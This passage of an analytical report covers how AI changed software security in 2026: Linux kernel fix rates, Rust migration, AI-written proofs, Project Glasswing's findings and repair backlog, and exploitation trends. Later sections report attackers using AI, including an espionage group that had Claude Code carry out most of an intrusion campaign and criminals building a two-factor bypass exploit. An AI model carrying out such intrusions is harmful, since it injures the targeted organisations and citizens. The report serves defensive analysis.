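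*Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026) used Claude models to analyse the Linux kernel's public history. From 2018 to 2025, kernel code of a given age received fixes at a nearly constant rate. The rate began to rise around the start of 2026. By the third quarter, code more than six months old was receiving fixes at about three times its historical rate, after allowing for better record-keeping.

The increase in fixes was largest in older code, which should have been the safest. Between April and September, code one to four years old received roughly 2.5 to 3 times as many fixes as expected, and code five to ten years old received four to six times as many. Many of these fixes were for memory errors. Fixes to older code that mentioned a use-after-free rose from 78 a quarter to 607, and those that mentioned an overflow or other out-of-bounds access rose from 96 to 712.

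AI probably caused much of the rise, although the records can't show exactly how much. Contributors disclosed using AI for about 30% of the fixes to older code, and kernel developers say actual use is far more widespread. First-time kernel contributors submitted 3,149 of these fixes in the third quarter of 2026, up from 258 in the last quarter of 2025.

*SoK* finds the same pattern more widely. Among flaws of known age, reports of severe flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent from July to October 2026 as in 2025. But the flaw's age is known for only 2–3% of vulnerability records outside the kernel.

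These results change what the half-life means. Code from eight years ago didn't suddenly get worse in 2026, so the old half-life must have measured mainly how quickly people found flaws. There are two ways to interpret the faster pace:

- AI may be finding the same flaws sooner. A threefold increase would cut the kernel's half-life from 3.3 years to 1.1, leaving 4% of flaws after five years instead of 35%. The number of fixes to old code should then start falling fairly soon.
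- AI may be finding flaws that earlier tools would never have found. In that case, old code contained many more flaws than the decay curve implied, and Google's estimate of how much safer it is was too optimistic.

Both are probably happening, but the larger increase in older code favours the second interpretation. Earlier tools had already removed the easy flaws there, so most of what remained was hard to find. Beale sees no sign yet that the fix rate is peaking for code of any age. The supply of flaws may still be shrinking, because improving tools could hide the decline for a while. Three growth curves fit Beale's data about equally well, but they predict fix rates of about 5, 8 and 25 times the historical level by the end of 2027.

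Android may be seeing a similar surge. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports more fixes in one month than the roughly 150 vulnerabilities that Google's figures imply for all of 2024, although the two counts may not cover the same components. The total doesn't show how many were memory errors, but if the share were still 20%, that month alone would have had about 40, more than Google projected for all of 2024.

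### Who gains from old flaws

Attackers can benefit from old code sooner. Defenders still have to write each fix and get it installed. In the longer run, defenders can use the same search to empty the old code of flaws. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) offers a model of when this works:

dU/dt = η − kλU − χ

U is the number of hidden flaws and η is the rate at which developers add new ones. λ is the rate at which people find each hidden flaw without AI, k is how many times faster AI makes the search, and χ covers flaws that disappear for other reasons, such as when developers delete old code. If χ is zero, the number of hidden flaws settles at:

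U = η / (kλ)

Tripling the speed of the search eventually cuts the number of hidden flaws to a third. Adding new flaws at a sixth of the old rate cuts the number to a sixth, and doing both cuts it to an eighteenth. If developers stop adding flaws, the search eventually finds all the remaining ones. Memory-safe languages therefore become more valuable when AI speeds up the search, because they keep developers from replacing the flaws that the search removes.

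However, U leaves out flaws that people have found but not yet fixed. *SoK* found that outside maintainers had fixed only 5–26% of the reports that several large programmes sent them in bulk, compared with 58–94% for programmes that selected their reports more carefully. Kernel developers have kept up better, but the share of fixes to older code that had a recorded test fell from 12% to 7% in a year.

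Fixing old C code also means writing more C. Before 2026, every 100 fixes to the kernel led to about eight further fixes within two years. Beale estimates that at the current pace of discovery, the number of further fixes within five years would nearly double, from 9 to 17 per 100. Fixes would still complete far more work than they create, but patching alone won't bring η to zero.

Google's advice to start with new code still seems right, since that is where developers add flaws. But leaving old code alone is riskier than it looked in 2024. Old components that handle untrusted data are now better candidates for replacement, especially if AI can translate them into Rust cheaply.

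### Unsafe code

About 4% of the Rust in Android is unsafe code, the main gap in Rust's protection. If those roughly 200,000 lines had as many flaws per line as C, they would contain about 200 flaws, but developers had found only one. Vander Stoep suggests several reasons, including that unsafe blocks keep most of Rust's checks, developers can isolate them behind safe code, and reviewers examine them more closely.

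Developers sometimes use unsafe code for speed. Google's *Memory safety for web fonts* describes a Rust replacement for Chrome's font-reading code that needed one unsafe operation, which treats raw bytes from the font file as structured data to avoid making extra copies. A developer can check one such operation far more carefully than an entire C library.

AI can also concentrate its search on the unsafe operations in memory-safe code. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a memory error in one such operation in a virtual machine monitor, the program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart on a shared computer. The monitor was written in a memory-safe language, but such programs have to handle raw memory addresses to communicate with hardware. The flaw lets a malicious customer's virtual machine write into the host program's memory.

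The attacker could easily crash the host this way, and might be able to use the flaw as part of an exploit chain. Mythos Preview failed to turn it into a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues don't say why, so the cause could be the flaw itself, the monitor's other protections or the limits of the model in April. A newer model might succeed. Even so, an attacker who wants to escape from a virtual machine has fewer places to look for memory errors if only the unsafe parts can contain them.

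Ordinary Rust programs also rely on unsafe code inside the libraries that come with the language. In November, Microsoft's FORGE Lab used AI agents to search two of the most basic ones, core and std. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) reports that the agents found several memory-safety bugs, some of which a program could trigger without containing any unsafe code itself. A flaw in these libraries could affect many programs, but one fix can correct them all once their developers rebuild them. The findings don't establish whether an attacker could exploit these bugs in a real program.

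### Logic errors and foreign code

Memory-safe languages such as Rust don't prevent logic errors, in which the code works as written but permits something it shouldn't. The Debian Linux project lists several recent examples in Chrome. In one, a missing permission check let a malicious browser extension bypass the rules that keep websites and privileged pages apart. In another, an incorrect check in the browser's developer tools could let an attacker run code outside the sandbox after tricking the user.

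By 2025, more than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities were flaws other than memory-safety bugs, such as logic errors. Across the industry, memory corruption made up about 35% of the zero-days that attackers used. Even a complete and immediate switch to memory-safe languages would therefore leave roughly two-thirds of those zero-days exploitable.

Counting flaws understates the benefit of memory-safe languages, though. Google says that memory errors tend to be more severe than other flaws, easier to reach remotely and useful for more kinds of attack. An attacker who can corrupt memory may be able to make a program do almost anything, while a missing permission check usually allows only one forbidden action.

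Code from other sources also limits the benefit of switching languages. A Rust program that calls a C library is exposed to the library's memory errors, and a phone runs software from chip makers and other suppliers as well as from Google. Firmware, the low-level software built into devices, is a particular concern because it often has high privileges and can't use many of the usual mitigations. Google has used Rust in some firmware for years and is working with Arm on a Rust version of the firmware that starts up many Arm-based devices. This work helps future devices much more than old ones whose makers rarely update them.

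### Chrome and other systems

Most of Chrome is still written in C++, and its share of memory-safety bugs shows no sign of falling as Android's did. Chromium's *Memory safety* reports that about 70% of the project's serious security bugs since 2015 were memory errors, based on 912 cases, and that half of those were use-after-free errors. *Memory Bugs Account for Most of Chrome's 353 New Security Fixes* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the October release of Chrome 156 fixed 163 memory-corruption flaws and 125 use-after-free flaws, which together make up 82% of the total if the two categories don't overlap. The 2026 count includes less serious flaws, so the share hasn't necessarily risen.

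AI has greatly increased the number of flaws that Google finds in Chrome. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *We fixed More Chrome Bugs in June Than Over Past 2 Years* (2026), two versions released in June fixed 1,072 security bugs, while the previous 23 versions combined fixed 1,036. That is about twelve times as many per version. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) credits its Gemini models with automating parts of how the company finds, assesses and fixes bugs. Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that by March, Google had received more bug reports from outsiders than in all of 2025.

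Google is combining several approaches in Chrome instead of waiting for a full rewrite. SecurityWeek reports that in the existing C++ code, Google is using MiraclePtr more widely, which makes many use-after-free errors harmless, and changing code to prevent out-of-bounds access. New components are moving to Rust, and AI models check code changes before developers add them to the browser.

The first components to be replaced are the ones that read untrusted files. Chrome has Rust replacements for its code that reads PNG images, web fonts and JSON, a common data format. Google's *Q4 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* says that the browser shipped to users no longer contains the old C library for PNG images, although some of Chromium's dependencies can still be built with it. Rust is also spreading to more privileged code. Google's *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* describes a test version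 in which Rust code helps decide what each web page's process may access. The team hopes this will make the security rules themselves more reliable, as well as prevent memory errors.

These components are good ones to replace, because attackers can send malicious pictures and fonts to almost anyone. But they are a small part of the browser, so replacing them can't lower Chrome's total by much.

The Linux kernel is at an earlier stage. Android's version of Linux 6.12 was the first Android kernel with Rust support, and it includes Google's first Rust driver in regular use. Google is also working with Arm and the software company Collabora on a Rust driver for graphics chips. Drivers are a sensible place to start, since they accounted for about half of the fixes to older kernel code between July and September. But fixes grew even faster in the kernel's core areas, which new Rust drivers don't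 make any safer.

Microsoft began adding Rust to the Windows kernel in 2023, four years after Miller proposed a move to safer languages. When Apple introduced MIE, it said it uses Swift for new code and to rewrite selected components. Neither fact shows how many flaws the change prevented, so Android's results are still the best guide to what these companies can expect.

### Government roadmaps

Governments have moved from recommending memory-safe languages to asking software makers for plans. CISA and the FBI advised makers of critical infrastructure software to publish a memory-safety roadmap by 1 January 2026 if their existing products used memory-unsafe languages. The roadmap should explain how the company will deal with its most important code first, such as code that handles network traffic or encryption. The advice is voluntary, so companies that missed the deadline faced no penalty.

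Companies that start moving to memory-safe languages now will need years to get results. Android took about five years to cut its memory errors to a sixth, even with the backing of Google, one of the world's richest software companies. At the same pace, a company that began in January 2026 would achieve that reduction in early 2031.

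## Trials of AI in code translation, proof and repair

AI might make work like Android's much cheaper, as it has exploits. Heelan argues that exploit writing suits AI agents because they can check their results automatically. If that is right, AI should also reduce the cost of a protection most where a computer can check the result. Computers can check mathematical proofs almost perfectly, and they can check whether translated code is memory-safe. It is much harder to check automatically that a translated or repaired program still does what its users need.

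### Translating C and C++ to Rust

DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs a programme called TRACTOR to automatically translate old C code into Rust. According to DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust*, it aims to match the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer by combining language models with software that analyses the C program. A team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the tools and publishes the benchmarks. Researchers at four universities received one award of $5 million, according to Barrett-Wilt (2025) in *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*. In ITPro's *DARPA wants to accelerate translation of C code to Rust*, TRACTOR's manager, Dan Wallach, described the programme's starting point as chatbot translations into safe Rust that are "often very good, but not always".

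Memory safety is the easier part to check. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes a translator that adds a line to each Rust file forbidding unsafe code. If the model uses any, the compiler rejects the file and the translator tries again. After a set number of failures, it outputs a partial translation rather than an unsafe one.

Some unsafe code remains where Rust code interacts with C. If a project translates only one component, the surrounding C code still passes it raw pointers, and Intel notes that the wrappers that accept them often need unsafe operations. Tools that start with a mechanical translation leave far more unsafe code. C2SaferRust (2025) first converts C into unsafe Rust, then uses a language model to improve it piece by piece. On a set of standard command-line programs, it removed at most 28% of the unsafe code.

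Researchers mostly check that a translation behaves like the original by running both on the same inputs. *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (2025) presents ACToR, in which one AI agent translates a program and another looks for inputs that make the Rust version behave differently from the C version. Each difference becomes a new test for the translator to pass. The final comparison uses inputs that did not come up during translation. ACToR translated 63 command-line programs without human help, and the translations passed more than 90% of the tests.

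That is impressive, but few users would accept a program that fails one test in ten. The programs were also small, averaging 485 lines. Translation mistakes can also create security problems. For example, if the Rust version omits a permission check, the translation has replaced a possible memory error with a logic error.

Larger projects were much harder for the models of early 2025. CRUST-Bench, a benchmark from that year, contains 100 C projects, each with tests and a hand-written outline of the safe Rust version. The best model, OpenAI's o1, solved 15 of them on the first attempt. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this result is a baseline, not an estimate of their current ability.

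A person working with AI agents can already convert much bigger programs. In February 2026, Andreas Kling, who leads the Ladybird browser project, used AI coding agents to translate part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. The work took about two weeks and produced about 25,000 lines of Rust. Kling chose what to translate and in what order, and required the old and new versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output.

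At that pace, 20 people could translate ten million lines in about 40 weeks. Most projects would go more slowly, because JavaScript engines have an unusually large set of public tests and a well-defined output to compare. An old device driver may have few tests, and its developers may not know which of its quirks other software depends on. Still, Google's view in 2024 that old code should mostly be left unchanged was based on people doing the rewriting. If AI does most of it, the effort of testing and reviewing the new version matters more than the effort of writing it.

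### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has some property, such as never writing outside its buffers. Someone first states this property precisely in a specification. A person or an AI system then writes the proof, and a small program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows.

The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At the RAND study's rate of about $805 per working day, that work would cost around $4 million, or nearly $500 per line of C, which few software makers would pay.

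Proof writing, like exploit writing, suits AI because each attempt can be checked automatically. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. He expected this to transform the economics of verification.

The largest test so far came ten months later. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. All are in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs to find failures. Each library comes with small test programs that feed it these inputs. A proof covers every possible input, of which a fuzzer can try only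 a tiny fraction.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out what the team proved. For 239 of these test programs, any input smaller than 64 MB leads to a normal exit, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). The guarantee holds within a mathematical model of the computer, in which:

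- the program runs on a RISC-V processor, a design much less common than those in PCs and phones
- it runs as a single thread and contains all its libraries in one file
- it has a fixed amount of memory, and Linux behaves as the model assumes.

The work took a few weeks. Even six weeks of full-time work by all 15 people named on Anthropic's page would be less than two person-years, not counting earlier work on the tools. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the output at a billion lines of proof, or roughly four million for each test program. That is more than anyone could read, but a sound checker would make reading it unnecessary.

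The comparison with seL4 overstates what the AI achieved, because the seL4 team proved much more. According to microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021), the seL4 proof shows that the machine code does what the kernel's specification requires. Claude proved only that the programs don't fail in certain ways, so a picture decoder that turned every file into a blank square could pass.

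But the absence of memory errors is the property that matters most for exploits. If the developers of the messaging app with the faulty picture decoder could prove that no picture under 64 MB makes the decoder misuse memory, an attacker would never find an overflow in it. No mitigation offers that guarantee. The proof would protect the app only if the app used the decoder the same way the test program did, on a processor that matched the proof's model. Apps often call libraries in ways that no test program does, and they usually run several threads at once.

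Claude could not prove every program, and it had to patch bugs in some before a proof was possible. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the specifications for the unproved programs. The proofs apply only to particular compiled files, so a developer who changes the code would have to update the proof. AI reduces that work, but a project would have to keep doing it.

Two later projects dealt with processors in wider use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, the processor design in most PCs and servers. The x86 design is harder to model than RISC-V, and the team combined AI models with expert guidance. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) presents proofs about the encryption library behind the messaging app Signal, on the type of processor that most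 phones use. One shows that someone who steals a user's current keys can't use them to decrypt older messages.

Google's proof is about 6.5 million lines long and depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions, three times the number of lines of C in seL4. The proof checker can't verify that those 26,000 lines are right, so people have to trust or review them. Verification therefore still needs a good deal of expert attention, though far less than before.

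Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that choosing the right specification and assumptions has become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. Their company sells verification services, which gives it a reason to stress the part that still needs experts, but Keles is also wary of the label "formally verified" because verified systems can still have bugs. For example, in Calif's October attack on the iPhone, the victim opened a PDF that could arrive through Signal. Proofs about Signal's encryption would probably not have helped, since the attack didn't need to break it.

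### Finding and repairing flaws

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested whether AI systems could repair software without human help. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched open-source programs totalling 54 million lines, in which the organisers had planted flaws. A repair had to remove the flaw without breaking the program's existing tests. Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't known about, and wrote repairs for 11.

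In 2025, AI could write a repair that passed the tests for about four-fifths of the planted flaws it found, at a cost well below an engineer's daily pay. But those are the combined results of seven systems, and planted flaws may be easier to repair than natural ones. A maintainer might also reject a repair that passes the tests.

Google and OpenAI announced similar systems in October 2025, both of which have people review the fixes. Google DeepMind's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and researchers reviewed each one before sending it. OpenAI's Aardvark found 92% of the known and planted flaws in a set of test projects. It suggests a repair for each flaw it finds, and a developer has to approve the repair.

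CodeMender also added annotations to libwebp, a widely used image library written in C, that let the compiler insert checks on the size of buffers. Attackers had used an overflow in that library against iPhones in 2023, and Google says the checks would have made it unexploitable. Compilers have offered such checks for some time, but people had to annotate old code by hand. If AI can do that reliably, deploying this existing mitigation will take much less work.

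Anthropic's Project Glasswing is much larger and provides the best data on what happens to a flaw after AI finds it. Since 7 April, it has given selected companies and open-source developers access to Mythos-class models. Anthropic also runs its own searches of open-source software, and its figures cover only those searches, up to 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
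| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be fixed | 629 |

Human review is the first delay in repairing flaws. Six outside firms try to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a report, and Anthropic calls this the rate-limiting step. They had checked only 17% of the findings. If they did nearly all of that in the seven months since April, checking the rest at the same pace would take almost three more years. The firms had confirmed over 6,000 flaws, but only 1,862 of the reports to maintainers had gone through their checks. Anthropic says many confirmed flaws are still waiting because of limited capacity.

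The checks may be stricter than they need to be for some purposes. Carlini and colleagues found that contractors who reviewed 198 early reports agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. In April, the researchers said they might eventually have to relax their review. By November, Anthropic had sent maintainers 3,225 findings without the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them.

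VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that curl's developers did not accept 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner as vulnerabilities, while outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they checked. Part of the gap is a matter of definition. The 94% includes bugs that had already been reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, and a real bug is not always a vulnerability that needs urgent repair. Curl is also one of the most heavily audited projects.

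Repair is the second bottleneck. Maintainers had fixed 12% of the flaws reported to them, as far as Anthropic knew, and had yet to acknowledge more than a quarter of the reports. VulnCheck gave a much lower rate of 0.6%, or 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeated the count of 217. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared VulnCheck's analysis with Anthropic's figures and concluded that only part of the criticism is justified.

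VulnCheck counted entries marked as fixed in a public ledger of 7,349 findings, while Anthropic's headline total is 629. VulnCheck also calculated its percentage from all the possible flaws, most of which maintainers did not yet know about. The 12% figure is a fairer measure of how maintainers have done, but the small number of fixes matters more than either percentage for judging whether AI has made software safer so far.

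The trend supports VulnCheck's main point. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings and 202 fixes in early September. Two months later there were nearly 12,000 more findings but only 15 more entries marked as fixed. The ledger probably lags behind the real number of fixes, but even 629 fixes in total would be a small share of what the models found in those two months.

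More encouragingly, ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to about 1,654 in November, or 23% of the ledger. If most of these are flaws that other people had also found, defenders using different tools are starting to find the same flaws, and attackers probably are too. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, such overlap helps defenders. But the rise may also reflect better record-keeping, or Anthropic's models reporting the same flaw twice.

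Organisations that repair their own software seem to do much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in Firefox, and Google fixed over a thousand in two versions of Chrome. *Java library vulnerabilities* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell has fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries, though the companies haven't said which libraries or how serious the flaws were. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by June. KIberblick notes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix flaws in their own products without the fixes appearing in Anthropic's figures. Glasswing may therefore have achieved far more than its public record shows, but outsiders can't check this.

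The difference is probably due to staffing. Google can pay engineers to review AI-written repairs full time, while many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. AI has reduced the work of finding a flaw and drafting a repair, but the time a maintainer needs to decide whether to trust the repair has fallen much less.

AI could help maintainers by writing working exploits, which show at once that a reported flaw is serious. Chauvin says software makers are already starting to ask for demonstrations instead of long written reports. Demonstrations could also help organisations decide which patches to install first. About 48,000 vulnerabilities became public in 2025, and many organisations have backlogs of tens of thousands of unpatched cases.

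### Who gains in the long run

Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers once software makers have adapted. They argue mainly from the history of fuzzing. When the first large-scale fuzzers appeared, people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws, and attackers did. But fuzzers are now an essential part of defence, and projects such as OSS-Fuzz continuously run them on important open-source software. Carlini and colleagues think developers will likewise use AI to remove flaws before they release new code.

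Chauvin agrees about finding flaws but expects AI exploit writing to strongly favour attackers for as long as they have good flaws to exploit. Both sides think the supply of flaws will eventually run out. They disagree mainly about what AI has in common with fuzzing, and about how much harm attackers can do in the meantime and by other means.

A fuzzer finds crashes but can't turn them into exploits, whereas AI does both, so the analogy between them is incomplete. Chauvin also thinks that fuzzing helped defenders less than it could have. It takes a lot of work to set up, so much critical software has had very little of it, and attackers could search the parts that nobody had fuzzed. AI models need much less preparation, which leaves attackers with fewer neglected places to look. AI should therefore help defenders find flaws more than fuzzing did, but unlike fuzzing, it should also help attackers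 exploit the flaws that are known.

The second assumption is that early access gives defenders a useful head start. Carlini and colleagues hoped that Glasswing would let defenders secure the most important systems before models of similar ability became widely available. Cheng and colleagues expected that to happen between November 2026 and May 2027, so the head start may already be ending. In open-source software, early access has exposed many flaws, but far fewer have been fixed. It has probably helped the large companies among Glasswing's partners more.

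A head start is also worth less if fixes reveal the flaws they repair. Open-source projects often keep a flaw secret under an embargo until a repaired version is ready, but parts of the work may be publicly visible. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) covers an article by Anil Madhavapeddy, who argues that AI agents can turn these clues into working exploits and proposes repairing and releasing faster. Mythos Preview turned eight of 18 Firefox security fixes into exploits, which suggests that the concern is realistic.

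How long a mitigation stays useful will also depend on which types of flaw remain. Chauvin expects a model that reads the right code to spot most severe flaws easily, except for use-after-free errors, flaws that depend on the exact timing of events, and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. If that is right, use-after-free errors will be among the last to run out, and memory tagging, which targets them, would stay useful for longer than mitigations aimed at simpler errors.

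Even flawless software wouldn't settle the dispute, because Chauvin worries most about attacks on live networks, which Carlini and colleagues' argument about fixing bugs before release doesn't address. AI agents could run these attacks patiently and cheaply against people and small companies who were never worth a criminal's time, for example by writing convincing messages to everyone in a victim's address book. Chauvin thinks AI intrusions might increase the cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people tenfold or more.

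The speed of repair probably matters most. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, if each side finds 90 of 100 flaws and defenders immediately fix all the flaws they find, an attacker can expect to have nine zero-days. If defenders have fixed only 12% of the flaws they found, as with the reports from Glasswing, the attacker can use about 80. More searching would barely change that number, but fixing everything already found would reduce it to nine.

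Some of those flaws will never be fixed. Chauvin points out that many connected devices and industrial systems rarely get updates, and some older ones can't install them. A translated library, a proof or an AI-written repair doesn't help a device that never receives it. Such a device's only protection against a newly discovered memory error is whatever mitigations its maker built in before selling it.

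## Records of real attacks and of how fast protections spread

A mitigation can offset the advantage AI gives attackers only if the target machine has it and it covers the attack used. Researchers have mostly tested AI against well-protected browsers, phones and kernels, but real attackers can pick easier targets. Records of break-ins are a fairly good guide to which targets attackers pick, but a much poorer guide to how often AI helped.

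### Attacks that begin before the fix

Time-to-exploit is the number of days from the release of a fix to the first known attack that uses the flaw. Kutscher, in *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of the yearly report by Google's Mandiant division, estimates that the mean fell to −7 days in 2025. A mean can be negative because a zero-day counts as a negative number. Suppose attackers used one flaw 46 days before its fix, and three others 3, 5 and 10 days after theirs:

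(−46 + 3 + 5 + 10) / 4 = −7 days

Attackers used three of these four flaws only after the fix, so a mean of −7 doesn't prove that most exploitation starts before the fix. A few zero-days that stayed secret for a long time could produce the same figure.

Most of the decline came before AI could write exploits. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives a mean of 63 days for 2018 and −1 for 2024, so 64 days of the 70-day decline had occurred by 2024. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* by IAPS, a policy research group, an AI model first discovered an unknown vulnerability in 2024, and reports of such discoveries were still in single or double digits through most of 2025. Attackers had become faster for other reasons. *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, 2026) mentions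 that Chinese espionage groups have become better at developing exploits quickly and sharing them with one another.

Other measures give very different numbers. In Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, the mean time until CISA lists a flaw as exploited fell from 61 days to 28.5, and the median fell from 8.5 to 5. IAPS cites a website that puts the average time from disclosure to exploitation at 2.3 years in 2018, 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours in April 2026. The last figure is probably too low. If the site groups flaws by year of disclosure, then by April its 2026 group could include only those exploited within about four months.

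All three measures fell, so we can be fairly confident that exploitation has become faster. This makes mitigations more valuable where they apply, because they can protect systems before a fix exists.

### How attackers got in

The two best-known yearly reports, from Verizon and Mandiant, agree that exploited flaws are now the most common way attackers get in. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) attributes 31% of breaches to them, up from 20% the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Stolen credentials, which used to be in first place, accounted for 13%, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*. In Mandiant's investigations, exploits accounted for 32% of intrusions, voice phishing for 11% and email phishing for 6%. Briefly's *M-Trends 2026* also gives 10% for cases where someone else had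 already compromised the victim and 9% for stolen credentials.

Verizon's finding was about exploited vulnerabilities in general, whoever found them, so it does not show an effect of AI. CGTN (2026) misreported it as "AI-detected vulnerabilities" overtaking stolen credentials. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that the data, which covers November 2024 to October 2025, predates the surge in AI vulnerability research. Kutscher also writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. This judgement deserves some weight because Google sells AI-based defences and had a commercial reason to claim the opposite.

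The flaws themselves were mostly of a kind that memory protections don't address. According to Help Net Security, the three that Mandiant saw exploited most often in 2025 were all zero-days in business software that companies expose to the internet:

- SAP NetWeaver didn't check properly whether a user was allowed to upload files.
- Oracle E-Business Suite didn't check properly who the user was, which let outsiders run code.
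- Microsoft SharePoint rebuilt program objects from data that an attacker could supply, an error known as unsafe deserialisation.

None of these flaws involves corrupting memory.

### What attackers have used AI for

The most detailed record is Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% had used Claude to develop malware and 65% to disguise files or code. Only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others inside a victim's network.

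This fits Heelan's argument that AI would help first with work that an attacker can do and check at home. But in the second half of the period, more users asked for help inside networks they had already entered. This is partly why the share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half to 56% in the second. Better detection may also explain some of the rise. The sample includes only Claude accounts with enough detail to classify.

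Verizon's report draws on the same data, so it is not independent confirmation. theCUBE Research reports that fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved less common techniques with few earlier examples in malware. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for breaking into systems. CGTN quotes Verizon as concluding that AI's main effect "is currently operational", meaning that AI automates and scales up familiar methods.

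One of the banned accounts belonged to an espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, carry out most of an intrusion campaign against governments and critical infrastructure in several countries. IAPS puts the automated share at 80–90%. The agent used a flaw that let it send requests through a public web server into the victim's internal network. It then collected keys and passwords and used them to reach other systems. People set the goals and directed the final theft of data. In the account by Guru and colleagues, none of these steps required corrupting memory.

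IAPS describes another case, from early 2026, in which a single attacker reportedly used AI against nine Mexican government organisations. In under two months, the attacker compromised hundreds of internal servers and took hundreds of millions of citizens' records. AI helped with scouting, adapting exploits and extracting data. If the report is right, one person did work that would once have taken a team, which is the kind of labour saving the cost models predict.

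### The first AI-built zero-day

In May 2026, Google announced the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the exploit as a script that bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. Several criminal groups planned to use it in a mass attack. Google alerted the tool's makers and thinks this may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' mistakes probably also hindered it.

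The flaw was an exception that a developer had written into the login rules. The attacker also needed a valid username and password. Memory mitigations do not apply to such a flaw, and a memory-safe language would not have prevented it.

Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks language models are particularly good at finding this type of flaw. Fuzzers look for crashes, so they miss a login rule with a bad exception, which doesn't cause one. A model can read the code, work out what the developer intended and detect that the exception contradicts it. If that is right, AI uncovers more of the flaws that mitigations don't cover, and stronger memory protections would push attackers towards them.

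Some attackers also seem interested in memory errors. A group that Google calls UNC2814 told the company's Gemini model to act as an expert in C and C++ security when looking for flaws in TP-Link router firmware and other targets. A North Korean group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. Google doesn't report that either group used the results in an attack.

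### The rise since September

The NCSC's November warning is the first official account of large numbers of AI-assisted attacks. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI agent run hacking tools by itself. Defenders originally built them to test their own networks. Martin writes that the most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and that the FBI has warned that criminals and state-backed groups are using it.

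According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacks. The tools did make attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper. An agent can find in minutes a forgotten key or an unprotected interface that people might have overlooked for years. The NCSC thinks good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The attacks are also noisy, so they are easy to detect, although later frameworks may be quieter.

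Three weeks earlier, the NCSC's annual review had been less alarming. Martin reported then that officials saw a surge in flaws found by software makers, but no matching rise in exploitation yet. The two statements are compatible, because an attacker who finds a forgotten key doesn't need to exploit a software flaw.

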